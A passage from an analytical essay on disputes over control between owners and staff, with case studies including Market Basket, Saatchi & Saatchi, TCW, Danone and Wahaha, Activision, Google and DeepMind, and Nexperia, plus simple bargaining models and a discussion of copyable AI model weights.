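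The directors then asked the Delaware court to confirm the dismissal under Section 225. By the trial, nobody disputed that they had followed the correct procedure, but Arthur T. argued that they had acted in bad faith to help his sisters win a family feud. Laster ruled against him in April 2026, applying the *business judgment rule*. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors acted honestly and with proper information, and asks only whether their decision was rational. Arthur T. had run the shops well, but Laster held that directors may also consider how a chief executive treats the board.

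The judgment also allows directors considerable secrecy. They can act through a committee without warning the chief executive, as ArentFox Schiff's *No Advance Notice Required* explains. They need not disclose what they will raise at a regular meeting, but a court can undo their decision if they actively mislead a fellow director, according to Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*.

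The staff stayed at work this time partly because the board had removed the people most likely to move first, in Granovetter's terms, before it asked anything of anyone else. The managers who knew how to run the warehouses were still there, so one employee's absence would have achieved less than in 2014. The sisters also said they wanted to keep the chain in the family, so staff had less reason to fear a sale, and the sisters didn't need their brother's money.

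The board's precautions may not fully explain why there was no walkout. Arthur T. has always denied that anyone planned one, and the chairman admitted at trial that he had not checked the reports he received. If there was no plan, the suspensions did not prevent a walkout. The retired executive's forecast is also consistent with there being no plan. Some employees probably kept quiet out of fear, so the absence of a walkout isn't evidence that most of them agreed with the board.

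The company has kept growing without him. In November 2024 the directors complained, among other things, that they had learned of a new site in Scarborough, Maine, only minutes before the public did. The new management scheduled that store's opening for 6 November 2026, according to WCYY's *Market Basket Sets Grand Opening Date For Scarborough, Maine, Store* (2026).

### Saatchi & Saatchi, 1994 to 1995

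At Saatchi & Saatchi, the dismissed leader started a competing business. Maurice Saatchi had founded the London advertising agency with his brother Charles and chaired the group that grew out of it. The group had overpaid for acquisitions and run up huge debts. The Los Angeles Times' *Co-Founder of Saatchi & Saatchi Ad Agency Scorns New Regime, Quits* reported that minority shareholders led by the Chicago fund manager David Herro had forced Charles off the board and then, in 1994, objected to a generous share-option deal for Maurice. On 16 December the company's managers forced Maurice out as chairman.

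His supporters had tried to prevent this. The brothers who controlled the confectionery company Mars had written to the group threatening to withdraw their business if he left, according to Marketing Week's *Zenith regains 5m from Mars* (1995). In a parting letter quoted by The Media Leader, Maurice complained that holders of about 30% of the shares had told the directors what to do, and that somebody had judged the loss of clients "a price worth paying".

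If he was right about that, the shareholders had made roughly the calculation in the earlier table of dismissals and decided the company could withstand the departures. The Independent reported that in January 1995 three of the most senior executives, including the creative director, resigned and made clear that they objected to the big shareholders' interference. British Airways and Mirror Group Newspapers took their advertising away within days.

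The losses were smaller than they looked. The Independent calculated that British Airways and Mirror Group together brought in less than £10 million a year, under 1.5% of the advertising group's revenue. Almost all the staff who left came from the London agency, which earned 7% of that revenue. But these figures date from January, when Mars, a far more important client, was still reviewing its advertising.

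Maurice's new agency won British Airways in May, in a contest that included his old firm. The airline spent about $96 million a year on advertising, and its chairman had close ties to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *British Airways Gives Account to New Saatchi* (1995). An agency keeps only a small part of what its clients spend, so this famous account was worth less than 1% of the group's revenue. Qantas, a quarter of which belonged to British Airways, followed with £28 million of advertising, The Media Leader's *New Saatchi Gains Quantas Account* reported. Other clients were less attached to him. Shortly before British Airways' decision, The Independent's *BA to provide ace in agency battle* counted three large accounts won by each agency since January and called it a draw.

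### TCW and DoubleLine, 2009 to 2011

The Los Angeles investment firm TCW, a subsidiary of the French bank Société Générale, had far more to lose. Its chief investment officer, Jeffrey Gundlach, oversaw more than 60% of the $110 billion it managed, mostly in bonds. TCW said Gundlach had threatened to leave and take his whole team. He denied wanting to go, and his lawyers showed the jury notes of an August 2009 meeting at which executives had discussed dismissing him. Both accounts could be partly true, since a firm that suspects a manager of planning to leave will look for a replacement, and a manager who notices this will start planning to leave.

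On 4 December 2009 TCW (2009) announced that it was buying Metropolitan West, a rival bond manager with about $30 billion and more than 115 employees. Metropolitan West's managers would immediately take over TCW's main bond accounts. Near the end of the same statement, TCW said it had removed Gundlach.

He set up a new firm, DoubleLine, within days. Nearly two-thirds of his 65-person team joined him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More brain drain from TCW* (2009). TCW said it had expected resignations, and it hired nearly 30 people from Metropolitan West. By the end of January, clients had withdrawn about $25 billion.

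Gundlach had overseen at least $66 billion, so clients withdrew at most 38% of it, even though most of his team had left. Most clients also didn't follow him to DoubleLine. The Los Angeles Times' *Star fund manager's ouster has cost TCW about $25 billion* reported that DoubleLine was managing only about $3 billion at that point. It still needed a regulator's approval to offer mutual funds, so ordinary investors who wanted to follow him had to wait until it launched its first in April 2010.

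TCW also gave investors and staff financial reasons to stay. In its specialised mortgage funds, it halved the management fee to 1% and cut its share of future profits from 20% to 5%, and $1.7 billion of the $3 billion in those funds remained. Société Générale gave Metropolitan West's partners 7.5% of TCW and then extended share ownership to about 150 employees, who would eventually hold 20% between them. The employees' shares are the unvested share award from the model, offered just when staff were deciding whether to leave.

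By June 2010 TCW managed about $109 billion, including about $30 billion from its purchase of Metropolitan West. Without the purchase, "I think TCW could have imploded", a Morningstar analyst said in the Los Angeles Times article *TCW under pressure to perform after split*. TCW later grew to $128 billion and DoubleLine to $35 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *TCW fund assets double to $40B since Gundlach's departure*.

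### Replacements, clients and explanations

The clearest difference between the owners who kept control and the one that gave way is whether they had people who could do the work. In 2014 Market Basket's board replaced the chief executive but had nobody to replace the buyers and warehouse staff. TCW bought a whole replacement team in advance. In 2025 Market Basket's board kept most of its experienced managers in place, which cost less than buying a team. Saatchi & Saatchi had no replacement team, but most of the group's business was outside the agency that people were leaving.

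Clients mattered differently in each business. Supermarket customers have no contract, so a boycott can hurt within days, but they can return just as fast. An advertising client may follow a person it trusts. An investor can withdraw money quickly, but may move it to a third firm rather than follow the manager. Owners are in a stronger position when what customers want stays with the company. The game publisher Activision was in this position in 2010, when many developers followed the dismissed heads of its studio Infinity Ward to a new company.

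How an owner explains a dismissal probably matters too, but the evidence is thinner. Market Basket's 2014 board said the new managers would help the company "maximize its potential", which can't have reassured staff who expected a sale. The successor board gave specific complaints about budgets and succession and promised that pay would not change. At Saatchi & Saatchi, the shareholders mostly talked about money. The Independent quoted a director of M&G, which owned more than 5% of the shares, who asked how clients would have felt if Maurice had lost £600 million of their shareholders' money. This was a fair point, but unlikely to persuade staff to stay. TCW at first gave no reason for removing Gundlach, but survived because it had a team ready.

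### Non-compete clauses

An owner can also make leaving harder with a *non-compete clause*, a contract term that bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. If such a clause reduces the value of leaving by 40 for the employee in the first example, leaving is worth only 20 + 20*x* to her, and the tipping point rises from 50% to 100%. A non-compete clause would have made no difference at Market Basket, because the strikers wanted their old jobs back.

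California has refused to enforce most non-compete clauses since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that stops a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. The state's Supreme Court held in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen* (2008) that this covers even narrow restrictions on employees. Since January 2024 the ban has also applied to clauses that employees signed in other states. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so they generally cannot use non-competes to stop their Californian staff from joining a rival.

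Most other American states enforce a non-compete if its length and scope are reasonable. A Massachusetts law in force since 2018 limits most non-competes to a year and bars employers from enforcing one against somebody they dismissed without cause. The Federal Trade Commission issued a rule in 2024 banning nearly all non-competes, but a court in Texas struck it down before it took effect, and the commission dropped its appeal in 2025.

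English courts also enforce reasonable clauses, but in *General Billposting v Atkinson* (1909) the House of Lords held that an employer who dismisses someone in breach of contract can't then hold him to his non-compete. A board that rushes a dismissal may therefore free the leader to compete at once. Saatchi & Saatchi did have contract terms it could use, and The Independent reported that the creative director could not join Maurice until he had overcome many legal obstacles.

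Despite California's ban, employees still owe their employer loyalty until they leave and may not use its trade secrets afterwards. TCW therefore sued Gundlach over information it said he had stolen and over his conduct while still on its payroll. The Los Angeles Times' *Jury renders split decision in TCW-Jeffrey Gundlach case* (2011) reported that in September 2011 a jury found he had breached his duty to TCW, but awarded the firm nothing for it. The jury also found that he had harmed TCW by misappropriating trade secrets, and left the damages for that to the judge. A witness for TCW put the royalties owed at $81.7 million. The jury ordered TCW to pay Gundlach and three colleagues $66.7 million in unpaid wages. By then DoubleLine was managing $16 billion, and the verdict did not require its staff to return to TCW.

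### How far to believe a letter

Signing a letter takes a minute, and signers lose nothing if the owner gives way. People may also sign because their manager has, or because their colleagues will notice a missing name. Some Market Basket employees who didn't join the protest said others harassed them for it. The staff letter backing Allen Wu didn't stop Arm China's new management from taking over. On the other hand, the store directors who warned Market Basket's board in 2013 turned out to be right.

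Suppose 90 of 100 employees sign a threat to resign. Perhaps 20 would leave regardless, 50 would leave if they thought most of their colleagues would, and 20 signed only because people were watching. If the 50 believe the letter, 70 people leave. If they doubt it, only 20 do. If 40% of the company's value depends on its staff staying, as in the earlier example, the owner would lose 28% of the company's value in the first case and 8% in the second. The owner should give way if it expects 70 people to leave and hold firm if it expects 20, but it can't tell which to expect from the number of signatures, which is 90 in both cases.

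A letter that began partly as a bluff can therefore become true. If enough people take it seriously, leaving may become the best choice even for those who signed only to show support.

What staff give up or commit to is better evidence. Going six weeks without pay is strong evidence, as is signing a contract with a new employer that includes a start date. The order of signatures also helps, because the first ten people to sign take a risk, while the ninetieth may risk more by refusing than by signing. An anonymous poll would show how many people privately hold the same view, and a researcher could compare teams whose managers signed early with teams whose managers didn't. The most direct test is to count how many signatories resign after the owner refuses to give way, but this can't be done if the owner gives in.

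## Who holds the brands, patents, money and computers

An owner whose staff walk out can usually hire others if the company keeps what its customers pay for, which may be a brand, a patent, a large budget or a building full of computers. But a parent company can own most of a subsidiary's shares and find that the subsidiary never held that asset, or that only the managers can access it.

Suppose a drinks business earns 100 a year while its owner and its managers work together. If they separate, the owner could earn 70 with the old brand and new managers, and the managers could earn 20 with a new brand. Separating would lose them 10 in total, so if they agree to stay together and split that 10 equally, the owner gets 75 and the managers get 25. If the managers hold the brand instead, they could earn 80 with it in rented factories, while the owner could earn 10 from the factories left behind.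 The same bargain then gives the owner 15 and the managers 85, although the owner has as many votes as before.

The four disputes below differ mainly in who was in which position:

| Dispute | Scarce asset | Legal holder | Who could actually use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danone and Zong Qinghou, 2007–09 | The Wahaha trademark | Wahaha Group, according to Chinese rulings; the joint venture, according to Danone | Zong, through the joint ventures and his own companies |
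| Kelly Zong and Wahaha's other shareholders, 2024–26 | The same trademark | Wahaha Group, in which she held 29.4% | Her factories, for as long as the group let them |
| Activision and the heads of Infinity Ward, 2010 | The Call of Duty games | Activision | Several studios that Activision owned |
| Google and DeepMind, about 2015–21 | Money and computers | Google | DeepMind, within the budget Google gave it |

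### Danone and Wahaha, 2007 to 2009

In 1996 the French food group Danone and a Hong Kong investor formed a joint venture with Wahaha Group, a drinks maker then owned by the city of Hangzhou. The two foreign investors paid in 500 million yuan and took 51%. Wahaha Group contributed its trademark, valued at 100 million yuan, and took 49%. According to the lawyer Steve Dickinson, whose account is summarised by his firm Harris Sliwoski, Wahaha Group considered itself the largest shareholder because the foreign investors split the 51%, until Danone bought out the other investor in 1998. Danone (2007) replied that a foreign majority had been part of the agreement from the beginning.

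The joint venture sold drinks for more than a decade under a trademark it probably never owned. China's Trademark Office refused the transfer to the venture because it held that a state-owned company's well-known mark belonged to the state. The partners could have ended or restructured the venture, but in 1999 they signed an exclusive licence that was meant to work like a sale. They registered only a shortened version of the licence because they feared the office would reject the full one. Bu (2011), in *Danone v. Wahaha*, adds that the office refused the transfer orally and did not officially confirm the refusal until June 2007.

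Danone let Wahaha's founder, Zong Qinghou, run the venture day to day, and he filled the management with relatives and people from Wahaha Group. The venture grew from 5 companies to 39, with annual sales of 18 billion yuan. From about 2000, Zong also built parallel companies outside the venture, partly owned through offshore firms linked to his wife and daughter. These companies sold the same drinks under the same name, reportedly through the same sales staff. Danone counted 39 parallel companies, with profits of 1.04 billion yuan in 2006, while Bu counts 61. Zong's side said Danone had always known about them.

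Danone first tried to buy into the parallel companies. In December 2006 its chairman signed an agreement with Zong to bring them into the joint venture, but Zong then refused to carry it out. In May 2007 Danone began arbitration in Stockholm, as the contract required, and on 4 June it filed suit in California against companies linked to Zong's family. Zong resigned as chairman of the joint venture within days, and Danone replaced him with its head of Asia, Emmanuel Faber.

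Danone now had the chairmanship and three of the five board seats, but Faber had trouble even entering the ventures' premises. Workers at the three main plants had signed a petition supporting Zong, a Wahaha spokesman told Xinhua (*Interim chairman of Wahaha remains absent*, 2007). The Hangzhou sales team published a letter that read "Danone, we reject you" (*Wahaha-Danone tensions spread to factory floor*, South China Morning Post). When employees protested outside his news conference in Shanghai, Faber asked reporters to imagine him trying to enter one of the factories (Wang, *Wahaha workers protest Danone bid*, 2007). Two weeks later he demanded the seals and business licences of seven ventures, and Wahaha answered that his appointment was illegal because the Chinese directors had not signed the resolutions (Wang, *Danone, Wahaha trade jabs*, 2007). In July 2008 the Stockholm tribunal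 still had to order that Danone be given free access to its own ventures' premises.

Some of this support was probably organised. Faber thought the open letters looked like the work of one person, and Zong's managers employed most of the signatories. The wholesalers also had a financial reason to stay on good terms with Zong. According to *宗馥莉接班两年，一地鸡毛* (张, 2026), since 1994 they had paid Wahaha a deposit worth 10% of their annual sales before it shipped them anything. With that much money in Zong's organisation, they were unlikely to side with a chairman who couldn't get into the warehouse.

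From 1 July 2007 Danone stopped consolidating Wahaha in its accounts and recorded only its share of the profit, although it still owned 51%. The change was the main reason Danone's reported sales in Asia fell by 30.2% that year. Best, writing in the trade press, called it "an admission, perhaps" that Danone no longer had complete control.

The rulings on the trademark conflicted. Arbitrators in Hangzhou decided that the 1996 transfer agreement was no longer in force because the Trademark Office had never approved it, and the city's intermediate court upheld their decision. The Stockholm tribunal decided on 30 September 2009 that Zong had broken his promises not to compete, and ordered him to stop unauthorised use of the marks and hand them to the joint venture. Danone settled the same day and sold its 51% stake to the Chinese side for €300 million.

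Danone gave up on the day it won in Stockholm. Bu points out that it would have had to enforce the award in Hangzhou, where the court had already ruled the other way. The price shows how little Danone's majority stake was worth by then. It accepted about $450 million for 51% of the official ventures, which had sold about €1 billion of drinks in 2006. It had earlier offered 4 billion yuan, roughly $520 million at the time, for 51% of the parallel companies.

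The failed trademark transfer gave local judges a respectable legal reason to rule for Zong, but a successful transfer might not have saved Danone. Zong would still have had the factories and the wholesalers, and local judges would still have heard the case. Dickinson's main advice to foreign partners is to secure the right to appoint the general manager and to keep at least one senior person inside the business. That would probably have alerted Danone to the parallel companies years earlier, when Zong had less to fall back on, but it would not have changed who owned the trademark.

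### The same trademark, 2024 to 2026

After Zong Qinghou died in 2024, his daughter Kelly Zong took over Wahaha Group, in which she held 29.4%. An investment company owned by a Hangzhou district government held 46%, and an employees' association held the remaining 24.6%. She also owned all of Hongsheng, which made Wahaha drinks under contract and had been one of the defendants in Danone's California suit.

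In February 2025 the group applied to move 387 trademarks to Hangzhou Wahaha Food, in which one of Kelly Zong's companies had 51%. The group explained that it had contributed the marks as capital when Wahaha Food was founded and was only completing the paperwork. Danone had once made a very similar argument, apparently about the same company. Wahaha's 2009 press release on PR Newswire, *Ownership of "Wahaha" Trademark Belongs to Wahaha Group*, described Wahaha Food as the joint venture under Danone's control. Kelly Zong's father had won that dispute by insisting that the transfer never took effect, but she now needed it to have taken effect. The district's investment company objected that nobody had told it or held a shareholder vote, and it stopped the transfer.

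She then tried to do without the Wahaha brand. In September 2025 Hongsheng told dealers that from 2026 it would sell everything under a new name, Waxiaozong. 张 reports that most dealers in the main markets refused to pay a deposit for it. Children's milk drinks that sold without advertising under the Wahaha name would have needed it under any other, and dealers would have been left with the unsold stock. Wahaha Group also warned some dealers that they would lose the right to sell Wahaha if they took on the new brand. Hongsheng dropped the plan after 41 days. Kelly Zong resigned as Wahaha Group's chairman that autumn, but her successor came from Hongsheng's legal department, so she may have kept some influence.

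She had the factories, the sales staff and, until she resigned, the top job. Her father had won with much the same things plus the brand, which suggests that the dealers in 2007 had been loyal to the brand as well as to him. The comparison is imperfect because she had also made enemies. She had dropped dealers who sold less than 3 million yuan a year, raised the targets for the rest, and moved employees onto Hongsheng contracts without their former profit shares. The last change cost ordinary staff an estimated 20% to 30% of their income, and nearly 700 current and former employees formed a group to fight it.

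The brand's holder has also fared poorly since its victory. 中华网's *宗馥莉把自己名字印在包装上 品牌切割再进一步* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a factory making drinks for Kelly Zong's own brand, KELLYONE, removed Wahaha from its company name. In late November reporters found several production lines idle at Wahaha's largest plant, and a source suggested that raw materials had run short. Yicai Global's *[Exclusive] Wahaha Shuts Multiple Production Lines at Chinese Drinks Giant’s Main Base* (2026) adds that Hongsheng had let 207 people go. Rivals were already taking Wahaha's customers, so the split may not be the main cause. Still, separating the brand from the factories resembles Hart and Moore's example of a yacht whose galley and hull have different owners. The chipmaker Nexperia later had a similar problem with its divided production.

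### Activision and Infinity Ward, 2010

Activision, an American video game publisher, bought the studio Infinity Ward in 2002 and owned Call of Duty, the series of war games the studio went on to create. Staff who left could not take the series with them. *Modern Warfare 2*, then the latest game, had taken in more than $1.5 billion within months of its release in November 2009, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Activision fires back at ex-Call of Duty developers, calling them ‘self-serving schemers’* (2010).

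On 1 March 2010 Activision dismissed the studio's two heads, Jason West and Vince Zampella, for alleged breach of contract and insubordination. AP (2010) reported that Activision had told investors in advance that it expected to lose key staff, and that it announced a new business unit for Call of Duty the day after the dismissals. West and Zampella sued for $36 million, saying Activision had dismissed them to avoid paying royalties. They also claimed a contractual right to control all games under the *Modern Warfare* name, according to GameSpot's *Fired Infinity Ward execs sue Activision*. That claim was probably worth far more than the royalties, because winning it would have given the two men control of part of the Call of Duty brand after they had left the company.

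Within six weeks they had founded a studio, Respawn, with money from Activision's chief rival, Electronic Arts, so the developers had a leader to follow and an employer ready to pay them. A former employee recalled in PC Gamer that Activision offered those who stayed their bonuses for *Modern Warfare 2* and a 50% raise. When this made people angrier, an executive reportedly told them to "just take the money and get over it". Between 40 and 46 of about 100 employees left, and 38 of them joined Respawn. Those who left included the last of the game's lead designers, according to GameSpot's *Last Modern Warfare 2 lead designers leave*.

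Another 38 current and former employees, 17 of whom still worked there, sued Activision over unpaid royalties (Los Angeles Times, 2010). They later added fraud claims, alleging that Activision had promised "enhanced royalties" in 2008 to keep them until the game was finished (Los Angeles Times, 2011). Activision in turn demanded $400 million from West, Zampella and Electronic Arts (Pham, 2010).

In the table of dismissals at the start, an owner does badly if 40% of a company's value leaves. Activision lost at least 40% of Infinity Ward's staff but far less than 40% of the value. Activision's studio Treyarch had already made several Call of Duty games while Infinity Ward was busy, and other developers, including Gray Matter and Spark Unlimited, had worked on sequels and spin-offs, according to Kotaku. Treyarch's next game, *Black Ops*, came out in November 2010 and took in about $650 million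 in five days, compared with $550 million for *Modern Warfare 2*. The remaining Infinity Ward staff made *Modern Warfare 3* with another Activision studio, Sledgehammer, and it took in $775 million in its first five days in November 2011.

Activision did lose something from the departures. In May 2012 it paid the group of employees $42 million, about 5% of what *Modern Warfare 3* took in those five days, and much of that was for bonuses they said they had already earned. It settled with West, Zampella and Electronic Arts the same month on undisclosed terms. The larger loss may be the games Activision never got to publish. Respawn made *Titanfall* and the very successful *Apex Legends*, and Electronic Arts agreed in 2017 to buy the studio for up to $455 million. Nobody can know whether the same people would have made those games at Activision.

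Call of Duty makes the general argument look slightly stronger than it is. Activision kept control because it owned the name and had a second experienced team, and the sales figures can't separate the effects of the two. Without a team able to make the next game, the brand would have faded in a few years.

### Google and DeepMind, 2015 to 2021

DeepMind's leaders wanted legal independence from Google, although Google had no wish to dismiss them. Google had bought the London AI laboratory in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. From around 2015, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a separate legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that their proposals included a form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. Google ended the talks in spring 2021. It also assigned ethics review of DeepMind's work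 to a board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

Ownership almost entirely explains Google's refusal. Every version of the plan required Google to sign away rights over a company it had bought, so it could keep things as they were by declining. Danone, by contrast, needed thousands of people to obey an order.

The need for funding, rather than ownership, was probably the main reason the founders stayed on after years of disappointing talks. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million and revenue of £266 million, which came from other companies in Google's parent group, Alphabet. Alphabet also wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Anybody who wanted to rebuild the laboratory elsewhere would have needed a backer willing to spend several hundred million pounds a year on research that produced little to sell. Few such backers existed, although Microsoft's $1 billion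 investment in OpenAI in 2019 shows there was at least one.

DeepMind seems to have depended on Google's computers mostly because it depended on Google's money. Google designs its own AI chips, and DeepMind used them in 2016 when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. But other firms rented out suitable machines, so a laboratory with enough money could have got most of what it needed elsewhere. Moving the software would still have taken time, and Google may have charged DeepMind less than the market price.

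If money was keeping people at DeepMind, more of them should have left once investors became keener on AI, and some prominent ones did. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to a job at Google, left in 2022 and raised $1.3 billion for his start-up Inflection the next year. Arthur Mensch left DeepMind in 2023 to co-found Mistral, which raised €105 million within weeks. A departing founder in 2023 could raise money for a new team, but Google kept the laboratory, and no investor could provide DeepMind's code, its data or the colleagues who stayed.

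The founders also had less reason to leave than the failed talks suggest. Google let DeepMind choose much of its own research and paid for it, which gave DeepMind a good deal of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put the DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined laboratory. He gained influence inside Google but none of the legal protection he had asked for. That protection would have mattered only if Google later wanted something he thought dangerous, and he would then have to rely on persuasion or a threat to leave.

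### Assets that both sides can use

A trademark or a supercomputer is useful to an owner largely because other people can't use it at the same time. Software is different because managers can leave with a copy while the owner keeps the original. The same is true of a model's *weights*, the numbers that an AI system learns in training and that determine how it behaves. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive.

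In the example of the drinks business, suppose the brand were replaced by an asset that both sides could copy. They would compete after separating, so the owner might earn 40 and the managers 45. Staying together would earn them 15 more in total, and an equal split of that gain would give the owner 47.5 and the managers 52.5. The owner's share is much less than the 75 it got with sole use of the asset, and much more than the 15 it got without it. Each side would lose only 7.5 by separating, so a dispute over a copied asset is more likely to end with two rival organisations than with one side giving in.

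In 2010 the software company Oracle acquired OpenOffice, a free alternative to Microsoft Office, along with its trademark, but the licence allowed anyone to copy the code. That September many of the leading developers used a copy to start a new project called LibreOffice. Oracle kept the name and the same code but had lost many of the people who improved it, and most versions of Linux soon switched to LibreOffice. In 2011 Oracle gave OpenOffice to a nonprofit foundation. The outcome was nearly the reverse of Activision's, because users of a free program cared more about future improvements than about its name.

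Paying for the computers doesn't give a company control of the model's weights either, unless a contract grants it. In October 2022 the start-up Runway published a new version of Stable Diffusion, an image generator Runway's researchers had helped develop. Stability AI, which had supplied the computing power, asked the website hosting the model to remove it. Runway replied that it was entitled to publish, and Stability withdrew the request. Google was in a much stronger position at DeepMind because it owned the laboratory as well as the machines.

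The law can restore some exclusivity. A patent is published, but its owner can ask a court to stop others from using the invention. Developers usually protect model weights by keeping them secret instead, and a court can't make stolen weights secret again by punishing the thief. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's Llama model, shortly after Meta had started giving them to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take them down, but copies kept circulating.

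A licence deliberately gives another party access, and its terms determine how much power that party gains. A customer who uses a model on the developer's servers loses access if the developer closes the account, while a partner with its own copy and the right to modify it can continue without the developer. The partner has a reason to keep the developer in business if the licence also covers future models, but may otherwise prefer to hire the developer's staff. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology made that option more realistic in November 2023.

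An owner with a mission has an extra problem, because it may want to stop a use altogether. In the earlier example, a foundation scored its company at −20 under a chief executive whose policy it thought harmful. If it dismissed him and 10% of the company's value left with departing staff, the score would be 83, assuming the leavers did a tenth of the harm elsewhere. With a copy of the model, they could do all of it, which would lower the score to 65, still far better than keeping him. Dismissal becomes the worse choice only if the leavers do more than five times as much harm as the company would have done. That could happen if they remove safeguards the company would have kept, or publish the weights.

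Copied weights also lose value quickly. A rival team with last year's model needs computers to run it, many more to train a successor, and people who know how to do both. An owner that has lost exclusive use of the weights can still keep the training hardware, the data and the unfinished next model, but only if the engineers who hold the passwords and the companies that rent out the machines continue to follow its instructions.

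## Partners and governments that take a side

When two people claim to speak for a company, its customers, suppliers and lenders, as well as government officials, have to choose between them, even though they rarely set out to decide who runs it. A supplier has to choose whose order to fill, a bank has to choose whose signature to accept, and a border officer has to decide whether to admit the new chief executive.

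Suppose a supplier ships goods that cost it 90 and bills the company 100. It earns 10 if the side that placed the order can still pay when the bill falls due, and loses 90 if it can't. So it should ship on credit only if it is at least 90% sure of being paid. If the two sides are evenly matched, neither can offer that assurance, and the goods go to whichever can pay in advance. But a customer such as a carmaker that loses 1,000 for lack of a chip costing 1 should order from both sides, and has little reason to care which side is lawful as long as the chips work.

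Governments can overrule both of them. A side that can't get an export licence can't deliver, however much its customers would like it to.

### Nexperia before the dispute

Nexperia, a chipmaker in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, makes simple components that carmakers and electronics firms buy by the billion. The Chinese electronics group Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive in 2020.

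Nexperia made its wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, in Hamburg and Manchester. It sent most of them to a plant in Dongguan, in southern China, which cut them into chips, then packaged and tested the chips. The head of the Chinese unit said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* that about 70% of shipments came from that plant.

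The American government was the first to take a side, putting Wingtech on its export blacklist in December 2024. In June 2025 American officials warned the Dutch that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, as court papers quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025) show. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by a blacklisted firm, which included Nexperia.

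### The split of October 2025

The next day the Dutch economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a law no minister had used since 1952. His order barred Nexperia and its 30 entities worldwide from changing their assets, intellectual property, business or personnel for a year. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) justifies the order by citing an "improper transfer" of assets, money and technology to a foreign entity, and attributes the transfer to Zhang. The order left the shares with Wingtech and let production continue.

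Some of Zhang's fellow directors had him removed through a separate case in the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with disputes inside companies. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, the judges saw well-founded reasons to doubt how Nexperia was run, including conflicts of interest and broken commitments to the Dutch government. They suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with a deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Wingtech's shares to an administrator.

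Nexperia's managers got a court to suspend the owner, whereas in the usual dispute an owner dismisses a manager who then resists. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* cites indications that Zhang had curtailed the powers of European managers and announced their dismissal, so they were defending their own jobs as well as the company. Just Auto reported that Wingtech appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, complaining that the judges had made the first orders in a single day without hearing its side. The government denies any part in the case.

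China's commerce ministry responded on 4 October by banning exports of certain components from Nexperia's Chinese plants. Two weeks later the Chinese unit told its staff to obey only domestic managers and reject instructions from abroad (Caixin Global's *Nexperia’s China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025)). The situation fits Barnard's account of authority. The employees had two sets of superiors, and the nearer one ran the plant and had the Chinese government's support.

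Headquarters had several ways to put pressure on them:

- **Wages.** A timeline in Caixin Global's *Wingtech Rebuts Nexperia Claims as Control Fight Threatens Global Chip Supply* (2025) has headquarters stopping the pay of Chinese staff. But an employee had confirmed a few days earlier that wages arrived on time. It isn't clear whether headquarters ever stopped them or the local managers simply paid instead.
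- **Computer access.** The Chinese unit's chief executive, Zhang Qiuming, later said that its systems went offline and that it could no longer reach data held abroad.
- **Wafers.** Headquarters stopped supplying Dongguan in late October. It accused the unit of refusing to pay for wafers, misappropriating the company seal and using unauthorised bank accounts, according to Caixin Global's *Nexperia Headquarters Rachets Up Feud With China Unit With Salvo of Accusations* (2025).

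If the last accusation is true, it explains much of the unit's ability to resist headquarters. A unit with its own bank accounts can collect money from customers and pay its staff, so headquarters can't force it to comply by cutting off its funds. To do this, the unit needs a bank willing to accept the local managers' signatures.

Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico, which gave their governments a reason to compromise. At the end of October the United States agreed to suspend its new ownership rule for a year, and China promised exemptions from its export ban. The Dutch minister suspended his order on 19 November, after 50 days.

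The company remained divided anyway. The minister couldn't restore Wingtech's votes, because the court had taken them. The managers in Dongguan kept ignoring the head office in Nijmegen after the export ban had eased.

### Each half replaces the other

After the split, Nijmegen had wafers but too few places to package them, while Dongguan had a packaging plant but no wafers. Both had a reason to make a deal, but each spent 2026 building or buying what it lacked instead.

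The Chinese unit turned to domestic manufacturers and in March announced small-batch production on 12-inch wafers. By May it had what it called an independent operations system, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). It expected to make its three main product lines entirely within China by the end of the year. China Daily is state-owned and was reporting a product launch, but its figures suggest only a partial recovery. The unit said it had delivered 40 billion chips in 11 months. Dongguan would previously have delivered about 71 billion in that time, if it handled 70% of the roughly 110 billion products Nexperia shipped each year.

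The Dutch company expanded packaging in Malaysia and the Philippines and had about 55 billion units of annual capacity by October. Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026) reports that it also signed partnerships with Tata Electronics of India and the American chipmaker Polar Semiconductor. Its third-quarter revenue was $389 million, about three-quarters of the whole group's quarterly average in 2024. It kept most of its sales after losing the plant that handled most of its shipments, probably because it still had the wafers, the patents and enough cash to pay other companies' factories.

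Some customers seem to have chosen neither side. Industry insiders told Yicai Global that rival manufacturers had probably taken part of the Chinese unit's market share.

### Amsterdam against Dongguan

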